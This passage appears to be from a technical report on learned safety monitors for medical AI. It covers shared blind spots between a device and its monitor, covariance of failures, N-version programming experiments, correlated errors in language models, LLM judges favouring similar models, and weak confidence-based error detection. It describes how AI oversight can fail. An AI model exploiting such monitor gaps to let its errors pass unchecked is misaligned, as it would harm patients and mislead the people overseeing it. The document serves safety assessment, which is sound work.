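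The checker needs stronger evidence when the evidence for the doer is weaker. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, underestimate this when they apply the doer/checker pattern to self-driving cars. ISO 26262, the road vehicle safety standard, grades requirements from A to D, with D the most demanding. Yang and Wang suggest pairing a hard-to-verify AI component that has a level D task with a simpler monitor verified to level B. The standard lets engineers split a level D requirement into two level B requirements, but then the AI component has to meet level B too. If nobody can verify the AI component to any level, the monitor has to meet level D by itself.

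A learned monitor may be as complicated as the device it checks, so its developers can't rely on simplicity to show that it is safe. Their argument depends much more on the monitor and the device failing in different situations.

### What a device and its monitor can share

Segregation under IEC 62304 stops one piece of software from interfering with another while they run. If the device crashes, the monitor keeps running, and the device cannot overwrite the monitor's threshold. But two models can make the same mistake without interfering with each other. Suppose a hospital runs a brain-bleed detector and its monitor on separate computers, but both models learned from scans on which radiologists had overlooked thin bleeds along the inside of the skull. Both models learned to classify such scans as normal, so when the next one arrives, both report no bleeding even though the computers are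 working correctly. Segregation does not prevent this error because both models acquired it during training.

The table lists nine things, besides code and hardware, that a learned monitor can share with its device. The examples are illustrations, not reported incidents.

| Shared element | One fault that would pass both | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The patient's record omits the potassium supplement she buys herself, so both models consider a higher dose of spironolactone safe | Have the monitor ask her about other medicines, or require a new potassium test |
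| Sensors | Paracetamol makes some glucose sensors read too high, so the controller proposes too much insulin and the monitor approves it | Require a finger-prick test before any unusually large dose |
| Training data | Both models learned from hospitals with few patients who had advanced kidney disease, and both underestimate how much a drug will raise such a patient's potassium | Train the monitor on data from other hospitals that treat many such patients |
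| Labels | Radiologists overlooked thin bleeds in the training scans, so both models treat them as normal | Have other radiologists label the monitor's scans, using follow-up scans where they exist |
| Foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to specific tasks) | The language model underlying both agents confuses hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug, with hydroxyzine, an antihistamine | Build the monitor on another company's model, and compare drug codes as well as names |
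| Prompts (the written instructions that a language model receives) | Someone copies a guideline summary with the wrong maximum dose into both prompts | Have a second clinician write the monitor's prompt from the original guideline |
| Human feedback | The clinicians who rate both agents prefer short messages, and both agents learn to accept messages without a safety warning | Train the monitor on errors that other clinicians have planted, or on what later happened to patients |
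| Developers | One team assumes that patients weigh themselves daily, so both programs treat a missing weight as "no change" and overlook fluid retention | Give the monitor to a team that works from the list of hazards, without the device's design documents |
| Update schedule | A single release gives both agents a new drug list that lacks an important interaction | Update one at a time, and run recorded cases through the old monitor before replacing it |

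Full separation is impossible because the monitor and the device have to judge the same patient. All five models in the largely separate Stanford monitor also missed 117 of the bleeds that the detector missed. Training on similar data may have contributed, but many of these bleeds were so faint that almost any model, even a better-separated one, might have missed them. A different kind of evidence, such as a repeat scan or a neurological examination, might have caught them.

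It can also be hard to find out what a monitor shares with its device. In the Stanford study's second test, the monitor checked an open-source detector from the same 2019 competition that had supplied the monitor's training scans, so the two probably shared much of their training data and labels. An outsider can't easily tell whether the commercial detector's manufacturer used those public scans too. Buying a language model from a second company leaves a similar doubt, because both companies may have trained on much the same medical text.

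Experiments sometimes assume more separation than a real device would have. In the simulated insulin studies, faults corrupted the controller's readings but not the monitor's. In a pump with a single sensor, the monitor would receive the same false readings, so its forecasts would start from the wrong glucose level.

Some kinds of separation cost much less than others. Having a second person write the monitor's prompt may take a few days of a clinician's time, while relabelling thousands of scans is expensive. Updating the device and the monitor separately can also create a risk. If the developer updates the device first, the old monitor has to check a version it hasn't been tested on. The developer can reduce this risk by first running the new device in shadow mode, on real cases but with its output hidden from clinicians.

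### Fixed rules and the UpDoc clearance

Developers can avoid most shared learned errors by using fixed rules instead of a second model. UpDoc, the company behind one of the ADVOCATE agents, already uses fixed rules in a diabetes app, which it describes as the first FDA-cleared medical software that uses patient-facing large language models (UpDoc, 2026). *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm determines the dose.

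On 23 December 2025, FDA (2025) cleared the prescription app (K253281), which gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician first enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the method for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, insulin taken and symptoms by typing or talking, and the app calculates the next dose solely from the clinician's protocol. The dose cannot change by more than 20% at a time unless the clinician sets another limit.

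FDA cleared the app as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin dose calculator in which patients enter data by keypad. The evidence consisted of software, cybersecurity and usability tests, with no clinical testing. The clearance also lets UpDoc make certain changes, such as adding languages, insulins and ways of entering data, without a new application. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* requires all such changes to keep the dosing logic *deterministic*, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

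Neither FDA document mentions a language model or rules that check a language model's proposed actions. In the cleared app, the rules calculate the dose themselves, so they have no proposed dose to check. In the company's ADVOCATE agent, clinician-built rules instead approve or block each proposed action. The clearance is therefore not evidence that ADVOCATE's arrangement works. It also does not cover the treatment of heart failure.

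Even in the cleared app, the rules depend on the conversation. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, a consultancy's analysis, infers from public documents that the language model turns what the patient says into structured facts and passes them to the rules. If a patient with dangerously low glucose says "sixty" and the model records 160, the rules may keep her dose the same or raise it, as the protocol requires for 160. Taking readings directly from a glucose meter, which the app can also do, removes this fault.

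The best argument for rules is that an assessor can check them completely. For example, a dosing rule might have three inputs: the current dose in whole units from 0 to 100, the average glucose in whole numbers from 40 to 400 mg/dL, and whether the patient has symptoms. These inputs have only 72,922 possible combinations, so a computer can compare the rule's answer with the protocol for every one in seconds. If all the answers match, the software follows the protocol in every case, although the protocol itself may still be wrong.

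A cautious default can partly cover hazards that nobody wrote a rule for. If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol doesn't mention, UpDoc's app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. This works in an app with one narrow task, but an agent that discusses every aspect of heart failure would constantly encounter unlisted situations, and locking on each one would send nearly every patient to a clinician.

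Learned monitors are strongest where the output is open-ended. Suppose the heart-failure agent tells a patient not to worry about the new swelling in her legs. The message mentions no drug or dose, so it breaks no dosing rule, but it could delay treatment for worsening heart failure. A language model can detect this danger in many different wordings. No assessor could check them all, since a 50-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰ possible versions, most of them nonsense. The assessor has to test a sample and estimate how often the monitor fails on the rest.

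The choice therefore depends on what the device can do. If it can only change a dose within set limits, rules should come first, and a learned monitor is worth adding only if its benefits justify the extra false alarms. Rules alone will miss serious hazards if the device can write freely to patients.

### Monitors generated from written requirements

Yang and Wang propose a middle course, the Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME). Engineers write each safety requirement in a precise mathematical language, and a program turns it into monitoring code. The monitor does not learn from data, but it can track several signals over time. It is meant to watch an AI model that nobody can fully verify.

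The language, *signal temporal logic*, describes how measurements may change over time. For the heart-failure agent, a requirement might be:

G( potassium > 5.5 → F[0, 24 h] clinician notified )

G means "always" and F means "at some point within this period". The rule requires that whenever potassium exceeds 5.5 mmol/L, a clinician is told within 24 hours. Unlike a gate, a timed rule can catch omissions, because it triggers an alarm when a required action doesn't happen.

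Before using the monitor, engineers test the requirements against simulated sensor faults and unusual conditions. If a requirement raises needless alarms or misses a real hazard, they adjust its limits. The program then generates the monitor's code, and engineers compare the monitor's verdicts with a separate evaluation of the same formulas. In use, the monitor reads the AI model's inputs and outputs without access to its internals. When the model violates a requirement, the monitor reports which requirement was violated and by how much, and triggers a safe state that engineers have verified separately.

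Yang and Wang tested FAME on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. They required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, so Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3.6%. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. With so few failures, the monitor's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 99%. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

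Yang and Wang counted a failure when the detector's output broke the written requirement, which is also what the monitor checks for. The result of 29 out of 31 therefore shows mainly that the generated code applies its rule correctly, and gives little information about how many dangerous situations the rule covers.

In the two missed cases, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue. The requirement covers only objects that the detector classifies as pedestrians, so it did not apply in either case. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and suggest a new rule against labeling a real pedestrian as a "statue". A simulator has a record of which objects are real pedestrians, but a car on the road would need a second source of information to apply the rule.

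Yang and Wang's suggested medical use has the same problem. In their example, software that reads chest X-rays confidently misses a small nodule. Under the proposed rule, if a nodule larger than 5 mm is present, the software must be more than 95% confident of cancer or send the case to a second, rule-based model. But something has to find and measure the nodule before the rule can apply. If that is the software that missed the nodule, the rule never applies. If it is another trained model, the monitor is partly learned, and only the final comparison can be completely verified. The 95% threshold would also send most detected nodules to the second model, since most small nodules are benign. Yang and Wang present the rule as an untested pattern and plan to study medical imaging later.

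Generated monitors are therefore most promising where the hazard shows up in measurements that do not come from the AI model. Potassium, blood pressure and glucose qualify if the monitor receives them directly from the laboratory or sensor. People also have to know the hazard in advance and agree on its limits, and Yang and Wang acknowledge that FAME is only as good as its specifications.

The heart-failure agent could combine all three kinds of check. Fixed rules could block doses above the protocol's limits, a generated monitor could track whether someone responds to a high potassium result, and a learned monitor could read the agent's messages. Each should be able to stop an action without the others being able to override it. A mistake by the learned monitor would then leave the dose limits intact. But each extra check would add false alarms, which would leave more patients waiting on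 their old dose.

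## How much protection is left when device and monitor fail together?

A monitor protects patients only if it catches the errors that the device makes. Suppose a device errs in 300 of 10,000 cases. If its monitor misses 5% of these errors, 15 get through. Now suppose that 60 of the 300 errors come from a blind spot that the monitor shares, and that it misses 80% of those. It then lets through 48 errors from the blind spot and 12 of the other 240, for a total of 60. Four times as many errors reach patients, although the monitor works as well as before outside the blind spot. Improving it outside the blind spot could stop at most 12 more errors, so 48 would still get through.

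### Average rates and covariance

The example follows a formula that holds for any device and monitor:

P(error gets through) = P(device errs) × P(monitor misses | device errs)

The vertical bar means "given that". With the blind spot, the device errs in 3% of cases and the monitor misses 20% of those errors, so an error gets through in 0.6% of cases. It is a mistake to use a miss rate from another source, such as a test on errors planted in ordinary cases, as the last term.

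The size of this mistake depends on how difficulty varies between cases. For each case x, let θ_D(x) be the chance that the device errs, and θ_M(x) the chance that the monitor would pass a wrong output. Let p_D and p_M be the averages of these chances over all cases. If nothing else links the two failures, the chance that both happen on case x is θ_D(x) × θ_M(x). The overall chance is the average of this product, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

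P(error gets through) = p_D × p_M + Cov(θ_D, θ_M)

The covariance is the average of (θ_D(x) − p_D) × (θ_M(x) − p_M). It is positive if cases that are hard for the device also tend to be hard for the monitor, and zero if the two difficulties are unrelated. A fault in a shared part, such as a glucose sensor, counts as a feature of the case, so it adds to the covariance.

Suppose the blind spot in the example consists of patients with advanced kidney disease, who make up 400 of the 10,000 cases:

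| Patients | Cases | Device errs | Errors | Monitor misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced kidney disease | 400 | 15% | 60 | 80% | 48 |
| All others | 9,600 | 2.5% | 240 | 5% | 12 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | 20% | 60 |

Averaged over all cases, the monitor's chance of passing a wrong output is 8%, because only 4% of the patients have kidney disease. Someone who planted errors in randomly chosen cases would measure this 8%, multiply it by the device's 3% error rate, and expect 24 errors to get through in 10,000 cases. The actual number is 60, and the covariance between the device's failures and the monitor's accounts for the other 36.

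The formula comes from research on running several programs that do the same job. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled how programmers tend to introduce faults that make programs fail together. In their model, both programs come from the same pool of possible programs, so the same cases are hard for both and the covariance becomes the variance of the difficulty. Because a variance is never negative, the two programs will fail together more often, on average, than if they failed independently, unless all cases are equally hard.

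Littlewood and Miller later allowed the two programs to come from different pools, which leads to the general formula above. The covariance can then be negative. If the monitor in the example had learned from kidney clinics and missed only 1% of the errors in kidney patients, about 13 errors would get through, slightly fewer than the 14.5 predicted from the average rates. In practice, according to Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, assessors typically don't know the covariance and can't easily estimate it.

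### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software very reliable by having several teams write the same program and using the majority answer. They assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily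 tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases if the failures had been independent. The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

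Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line if they form an angle of 180 degrees. Students at different universities shared such faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

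The counts for individual pairs of programs are especially relevant to monitors. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 of the million cases, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on 936, or 0.09%. If these failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed together. Instead, the Irvine program failed on all 323 cases, so despite its low overall failure rate, it never had the right answer when the Virginia program was wrong. Comparing the two might still have revealed some failures, since they could have been wrong in different ways. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on the same case as any of the nine Virginia programs. Distinguishing the good pairing from the bad one required testing both programs in each pair on the same cases.

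Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of the method, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that Knight and Leveson had measured the quality of casual classroom programming, that the acceptance tests were inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before acceptance.

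In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA study had counted identical faults, whereas the question is whether programs fail on the same cases, and different faults can also cause that. They found no sign in the published papers that the UCLA study had tested for independence. They also reported that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had run 20 programs on 921,000 cases and rejected independence too. This is one side's account of the dispute, but the NASA result is hard to dismiss because the group used a development method close to UCLA's.

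The reply also contains evidence that redundancy helps. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on average about 700 times per million cases, and a majority vote of three failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, the vote would have failed about once per million cases. Voting therefore made the system about 18 times more reliable, compared with over 600 times if failures had been independent.

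AI systems that write programs share mistakes too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 programs written by AI coding agents, 48 of which passed the acceptance test. According to Shape of Code, two or more programs failed on the same case 426 times in Pascal and 424 times each in Python and Rust. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of such cases would have been 6, 57 and 6.

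The detector missed 532 bleeds, and all five models of the Stanford monitor also missed 117 of them. Independent errors would not explain this much overlap. Even if each model had independently missed half of the 532, all five would have missed only about 17 of the same bleeds.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. Independence is easier to assess for medical monitors because they miss errors often enough for an assessor to count the misses.

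### Errors that language models share

Most supervisory agents use language models, and different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 33%. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choices.

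These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they are not miss rates. Suppose a monitor answers each question itself and flags the device when the two answers differ. If the monitor is wrong on half of the device's errors, and gives the same wrong answer as the device on 60% of that half, it misses 30% of the device's errors.

Using a monitor from another company adds only a little protection. In the ten-option comparison, agreement on errors was about 7 percentage points higher when models came from the same company and about 8 points higher when they shared an underlying architecture. In the four-option comparison, sharing a company added only 2 points, and the models' accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues' figures imply that agreement rises from 60% to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. A developer who pairs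 the best models from two companies may therefore get more similar errors than one who pairs two weaker models from the same company, although the better models will make fewer errors in total.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on numerical estimates. Their errors were so similar that 30 answers from different models were worth about as much as 1.65 independent answers. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than across families.

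Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the agreement, since two models that both give the right answer would both be marked wrong. However, the study of small models flagged only 5.5% of its questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. Adjudicators of medical cases can make similar mistakes, so an assessor should recheck cases where the device and the monitor both contradict the official answer.

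Judging another model's answers is closer to what a monitor does. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had 39 models answer 8,707 questions in free text. Nine models acted as judges and marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct one. To measure how similar a judge was to the model it judged, Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of the same questions and computed

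κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy as the real ones would agree. For example, if two unrelated models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, they are both right on 64% and happen to share a wrong answer on about 1%, so they agree on 65%. If the real models agree on 79%, κ is about 0.4. A κ of zero means the models agree no more often than their accuracy implies.

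All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and tend to resemble a good judge more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller model from its own family 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% versus 41%).

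Kim and colleagues found a similar bias when they used one model's answers to grade other models. That model accepted wrong answers that matched its own, which made weaker models look better than they were. It also rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong, so it underrated models better than itself. A monitor with this problem would miss errors it shared with the device and raise false alarms about a device more accurate than itself.

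Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even if they come from different developers. The models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the similarity may have changed since. The judges also had to rely on what they had learned in training. A monitor that checks a potassium value against the patient's record depends less on such knowledge, although it could still make the same error as the device about which value is dangerous.

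No medical study appears to have repeated the judge experiment. The closest evidence concerns groups of models that answer medical questions by vote. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), groups of three gained little or nothing over their best member. One group scored 0.6 percentage points higher under one condition, and another scored 2.9 points lower. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) cites language models' "stronger shared failure modes" on medical queries as a reason for testing on them. In bioengineering, *BioEVAL* (2026) found that the most accurate models tended to fail on many of the same questions. This evidence makes shared errors likely in medical monitors, but it doesn't provide a miss rate for any of them.

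Disagreement between models can be a useful warning even when voting performs poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of questions. If the other 14 models monitored the best one and any disagreement raised a flag, they would miss at most 17% of its errors. They would also raise a false alarm whenever the best model was right and even one weaker model was wrong.

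### Could a monitor be perfect?

Littlewood and Rushby showed how to avoid estimating the covariance when the second component is very simple. They had in mind the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

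Let p_A be the probability that the complex system, A, fails when the reactor needs to shut down. Let p_B be the probability that the simple system, B, is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. If B is perfect, the reactor always shuts down. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does. This gives an upper limit:

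P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

We can multiply the two probabilities because whether B is perfect does not depend on the situation. A may have failed because the situation was hard, but that gives no information about whether B is perfect.

An assessor who sees A fail may still start to doubt the requirements behind both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for common causes, so the limit becomes C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B. In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100. The result is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C.

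The way alarms are handled can make a device and its monitor fail together. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because a faulty computer had failed to transfer fuel to their tanks. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that unit's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. A hospital would create the same weakness if it showed clinicians the monitor's flags only when the device also reported low confidence.

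The argument about perfection can't support a learned monitor. A single missed error in testing proves that the monitor is imperfect, so p_B becomes 1 and the limit becomes p_A, the device's error rate without any monitor. In the kidney example, that is 300 errors in 10,000 cases. The Stanford monitor has already missed errors, so any safety credit for it has to be based on its measured miss rate.

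Even a test with no misses would not be enough. If a dose of insulin harms only one of two patients with identical glucose readings, a monitor that has only the readings must either flag both or miss the harm.

A claim of perfection is easier to justify for a fixed rule, because an assessor can sometimes check every possible input. But this only covers the property that the rule tests, which may be a poor indicator of danger. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. As designed, the monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

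The same limitation applies to a maximum dose in the heart-failure agent. Software that blocks every dose above the maximum may be perfect at this task, so Littlewood and Rushby's argument applies to those overdoses, but not to a dose below the maximum that is still too high for a patient with failing kidneys. The rule's protection against such doses varies by patient, so the covariance matters again.

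### What an assessor should measure

An assessor mainly needs to know what share of the device's own errors the monitor misses. To measure this, reviewers have to adjudicate cases that the monitor passed as well as cases that it flagged, because the missed errors are all among the passed cases. Planted errors can supplement this test for hazards that the device rarely produces, but they can't replace it. In the kidney example, they would give a miss rate of 8% when the true rate is 20%.

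The assessor should also break the misses down by suspected shared cause. An overall miss rate of 20% could mean that the monitor misses a fifth of the errors in every group, in which case a lower threshold might help. It could also mean that the monitor misses 80% of the errors in kidney patients and 5% in everyone else. In that case, the developer could remove some of what the two models share, or send every proposal for a kidney patient straight to a clinician. Sending them to a clinician would add at most 400 reviews per 10,000 cases and could stop 48 of the 60 errors that now get through.

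The groups should come from an analysis of what the device and the monitor share, such as training data, sensors or an underlying language model. The assessor should choose them before seeing the monitor's results because, with many groups, a few will look bad by chance. Each group also needs enough errors for a useful estimate, which may require collecting more cases of a rare kind.

Some shared causes will be missing from the list, so reviewers should read the missed errors one by one and look for other similarities. If several involve, say, patients who had recently changed pharmacies, the assessor can add that group to the list and test it on new cases.

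## How do learned monitors themselves fail?

A monitor that shares nothing with its device can still fail, because it is a trained model with its own weaknesses. Some weaknesses, such as a poor choice of what to detect, exist from the start. Others appear later, when someone updates the device or clinicians get used to having a monitor.

### Detecting unusual inputs instead of errors

Input monitors flag cases that differ from the device's training data, on the assumption that the device will get those cases wrong. Suppose a bleed detector trained on adults reads 10,000 adult head scans and 100 infant head scans, and errs on 500 of the adult scans (5%) and 60 of the infant scans (60%). An input monitor that flagged every infant scan and no adult scan would correctly separate the unfamiliar scans from the familiar ones. But it would catch only 60 of the 560 errors (11%), and it would raise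 40 false alarms on infant scans that the detector had read correctly.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much protection such a perfect monitor would give. They used ordinary photographs and pictures of house numbers, not medical images. They added three kinds of unusual images to each test set: objects the network had not been trained to identify, images with changed brightness or sharpness, and images deliberately altered to fool the network. Because they knew which images were unusual, they could simulate a monitor that always recognised them and count how many of the network's errors it caught.

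In at least half of the 18 experiments with unknown objects by Guérin and colleagues, a monitor that flagged every unusual image and no ordinary ones missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on ordinary images. Unknown objects should be the easiest kind of unusual image for the monitor, since the network is always wrong about them. The monitor missed a larger share of errors with the other two kinds. A hospital would probably see worse results, because most of its scans are ordinary, whereas the experiments added whole datasets of unusual images.

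False alarms were a problem too. One network was right on 94% of the original photographs and still right on 80% after a moderate increase in brightness. If a monitor flagged all the brightened photographs, four out of five flags would be false alarms.

Guérin and colleagues argue that developers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. They define a model's *scope* as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and the monitor should flag everything outside that scope. Dario and colleagues have since adopted this distinction for aircraft landing systems. The choice of test matters in practice, because the comparison between six published monitors changed when Guérin and colleagues scored them on errors.

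Medical images add a further difficulty because monitors often fail even to recognise unusual ones. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 monitoring methods on 14 medical datasets. They trained one network to classify cells in tumour tissue, one to name instruments in gallbladder surgery and one to recognise Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. They then showed each network related but unfamiliar images, such as pictures of robotic instruments from kidney operations on pigs.

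The table gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) for three of the methods. AUROC here is the chance that the monitor scores a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Monitoring method | Tumour cells | Surgical instruments | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, features from several layers of the network | 92% | 97% | 99% |
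| Mahalanobis distance, features from one layer | 63% | 76% | 96% |
| The network's own confidence | 56% | 50% | 54% |

The network's confidence was nearly useless for detecting unfamiliar images and sometimes misleading. The instrument classifier's average confidence was 79% when it identified a "grasper" in familiar images, but 94% when it gave the same answer for robotic instruments, which it had never seen. A monitor that flags low confidence would therefore tend to flag the robotic instruments less often.

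Developers have to tune the best method on examples of unusual images, which they may not have for the most important hazards. Gutbrod and colleagues also found that it relied heavily on visible differences in equipment and staining, and did much worse when the unfamiliar images showed a different type of tumour but came from the same scanner and institution. The benchmark measures only whether a method recognises unfamiliar images, so even a score of 99% doesn't show how many diagnostic errors the method would catch.

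One easy remedy is to remove the cases the device gets wrong from the data that define "normal" for the monitor. When Guérin and colleagues did this with one type of monitor, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77% on average, and the share of its flags that were correct barely changed. The improvement was consistent but small, and the monitor would still miss errors on ordinary-looking scans.

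### Ranking errors badly

A confidence monitor only works if the device's wrong answers tend to score lower than its right ones. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and retinal photographs. The simplest was the device's own score for its chosen answer. The others included Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles.

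None of the elaborate scores consistently beat the simple one. The simple score was useful, with an AUROC (here, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one) above 75% on every dataset. But on most datasets, a monitor that flagged 20% of the correct answers still missed a large share of the errors. Ensembles diagnosed more accurately than single models but weren't consistently better at identifying their own mistakes. This isn't direct evidence against the Stanford monitor, because its five models check a separate device.

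*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), which reviews later work, also reports that elaborate scores rarely beat the simple ones and that no single score was best across medical images from changing sources.

Recalibration, the usual remedy for overconfidence, does not solve this problem. Bernhardt and colleagues show why with two imaginary models that always give the same answers. The first model's score equals its true chance of being right. The second model's score is

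0.9 + 0.1 × (chance of being right)

so an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets a score of 0.96. With a threshold of 0.8, a monitor would never flag the second model. Recalibration would correct its scores and make the threshold useful again. But both models put their answers in the same order, and in a simulation of 10,000 cases both had an AUROC of 82%. If a device is more confident about some of its errors than about many of its correct answers, rescaling the scores leaves those errors near the top.

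A much larger test on chest X-rays shows how weak the ranking can be. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as fluid around the lungs. Between 47% and 66% of the positive findings were wrong, so a good monitor would have been very useful.

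The best simple signal was the distance between the network's score and its threshold for calling a finding positive. For positive findings, this distance had an AUROC of only 61% to 69%, depending on the network and the hospital. It was better at identifying missed findings, with an AUROC of 70% to 84%.

In Hanoi, 57% of one network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced that share to 42%. A monitor that flagged the less confident half would have caught about 63% of the false findings, but it would also have flagged about 33% of the true ones.

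Hospitals often show radiologists a heatmap of the image areas that influenced the device, so they can notice when it relied on the wrong area. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a computer could use these maps to detect errors. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to the confidence signals. In the main test, this raised the AUROC by at most about one percentage point. The maps also located disease poorly. For one network, the brightest point fell inside the area radiologists had outlined for 58% of findings, while points marked by other radiologists did so for 89%.

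*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes one of two newer ways to look for confident errors. A confidence score reduces everything the network has computed to one number, so a typical image and a strange one can receive the same score. The method therefore adds a measure of how typical the image's features are for the chosen answer. With this addition, it did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 combinations of networks and changed images, but the images were not medical.

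*Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025) describes a method for chest X-rays that makes small, clinically plausible changes to an image and flags the case if the network's internal features change a lot. This can reveal a confident answer that rests on unstable evidence. Chapagai and colleagues tested a related signal, whether the answer itself stays the same after small changes, and it beat plain confidence in only one of six comparisons, which suggests caution. Neither method can catch an error that is confident, stable and based on a typical-looking image.

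### Reacting to small changes

Small input errors can also change the monitor's output. Glucose sensors are rarely exact, and an insulin monitor may calculate a rate of change from two readings, which makes the error worse. Suppose a patient's glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL every five minutes, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 mg/dL. The difference between two readings then has an error with a standard deviation of 4.2 mg/dL. About 32% of the time, the readings will show glucose as steady or rising.

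These errors would affect the insulin monitor of Zhou and colleagues, in which one rule forbids extra insulin only if glucose is falling. The rule would be inactive for about a third of the readings even though the danger was real. Comparing readings 15 minutes apart would reduce this to 8%, because the real fall grows to 6 mg/dL while the random error stays the same. But the monitor would then take longer to detect a new fall.

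The calculation assumes that each error is independent of the last. Real sensor errors often persist, for example when the patient lies on the sensor. A persistent error has less effect on the rate of change, but it makes the measured glucose level wrong, and averaging more readings from the same sensor does not correct it.

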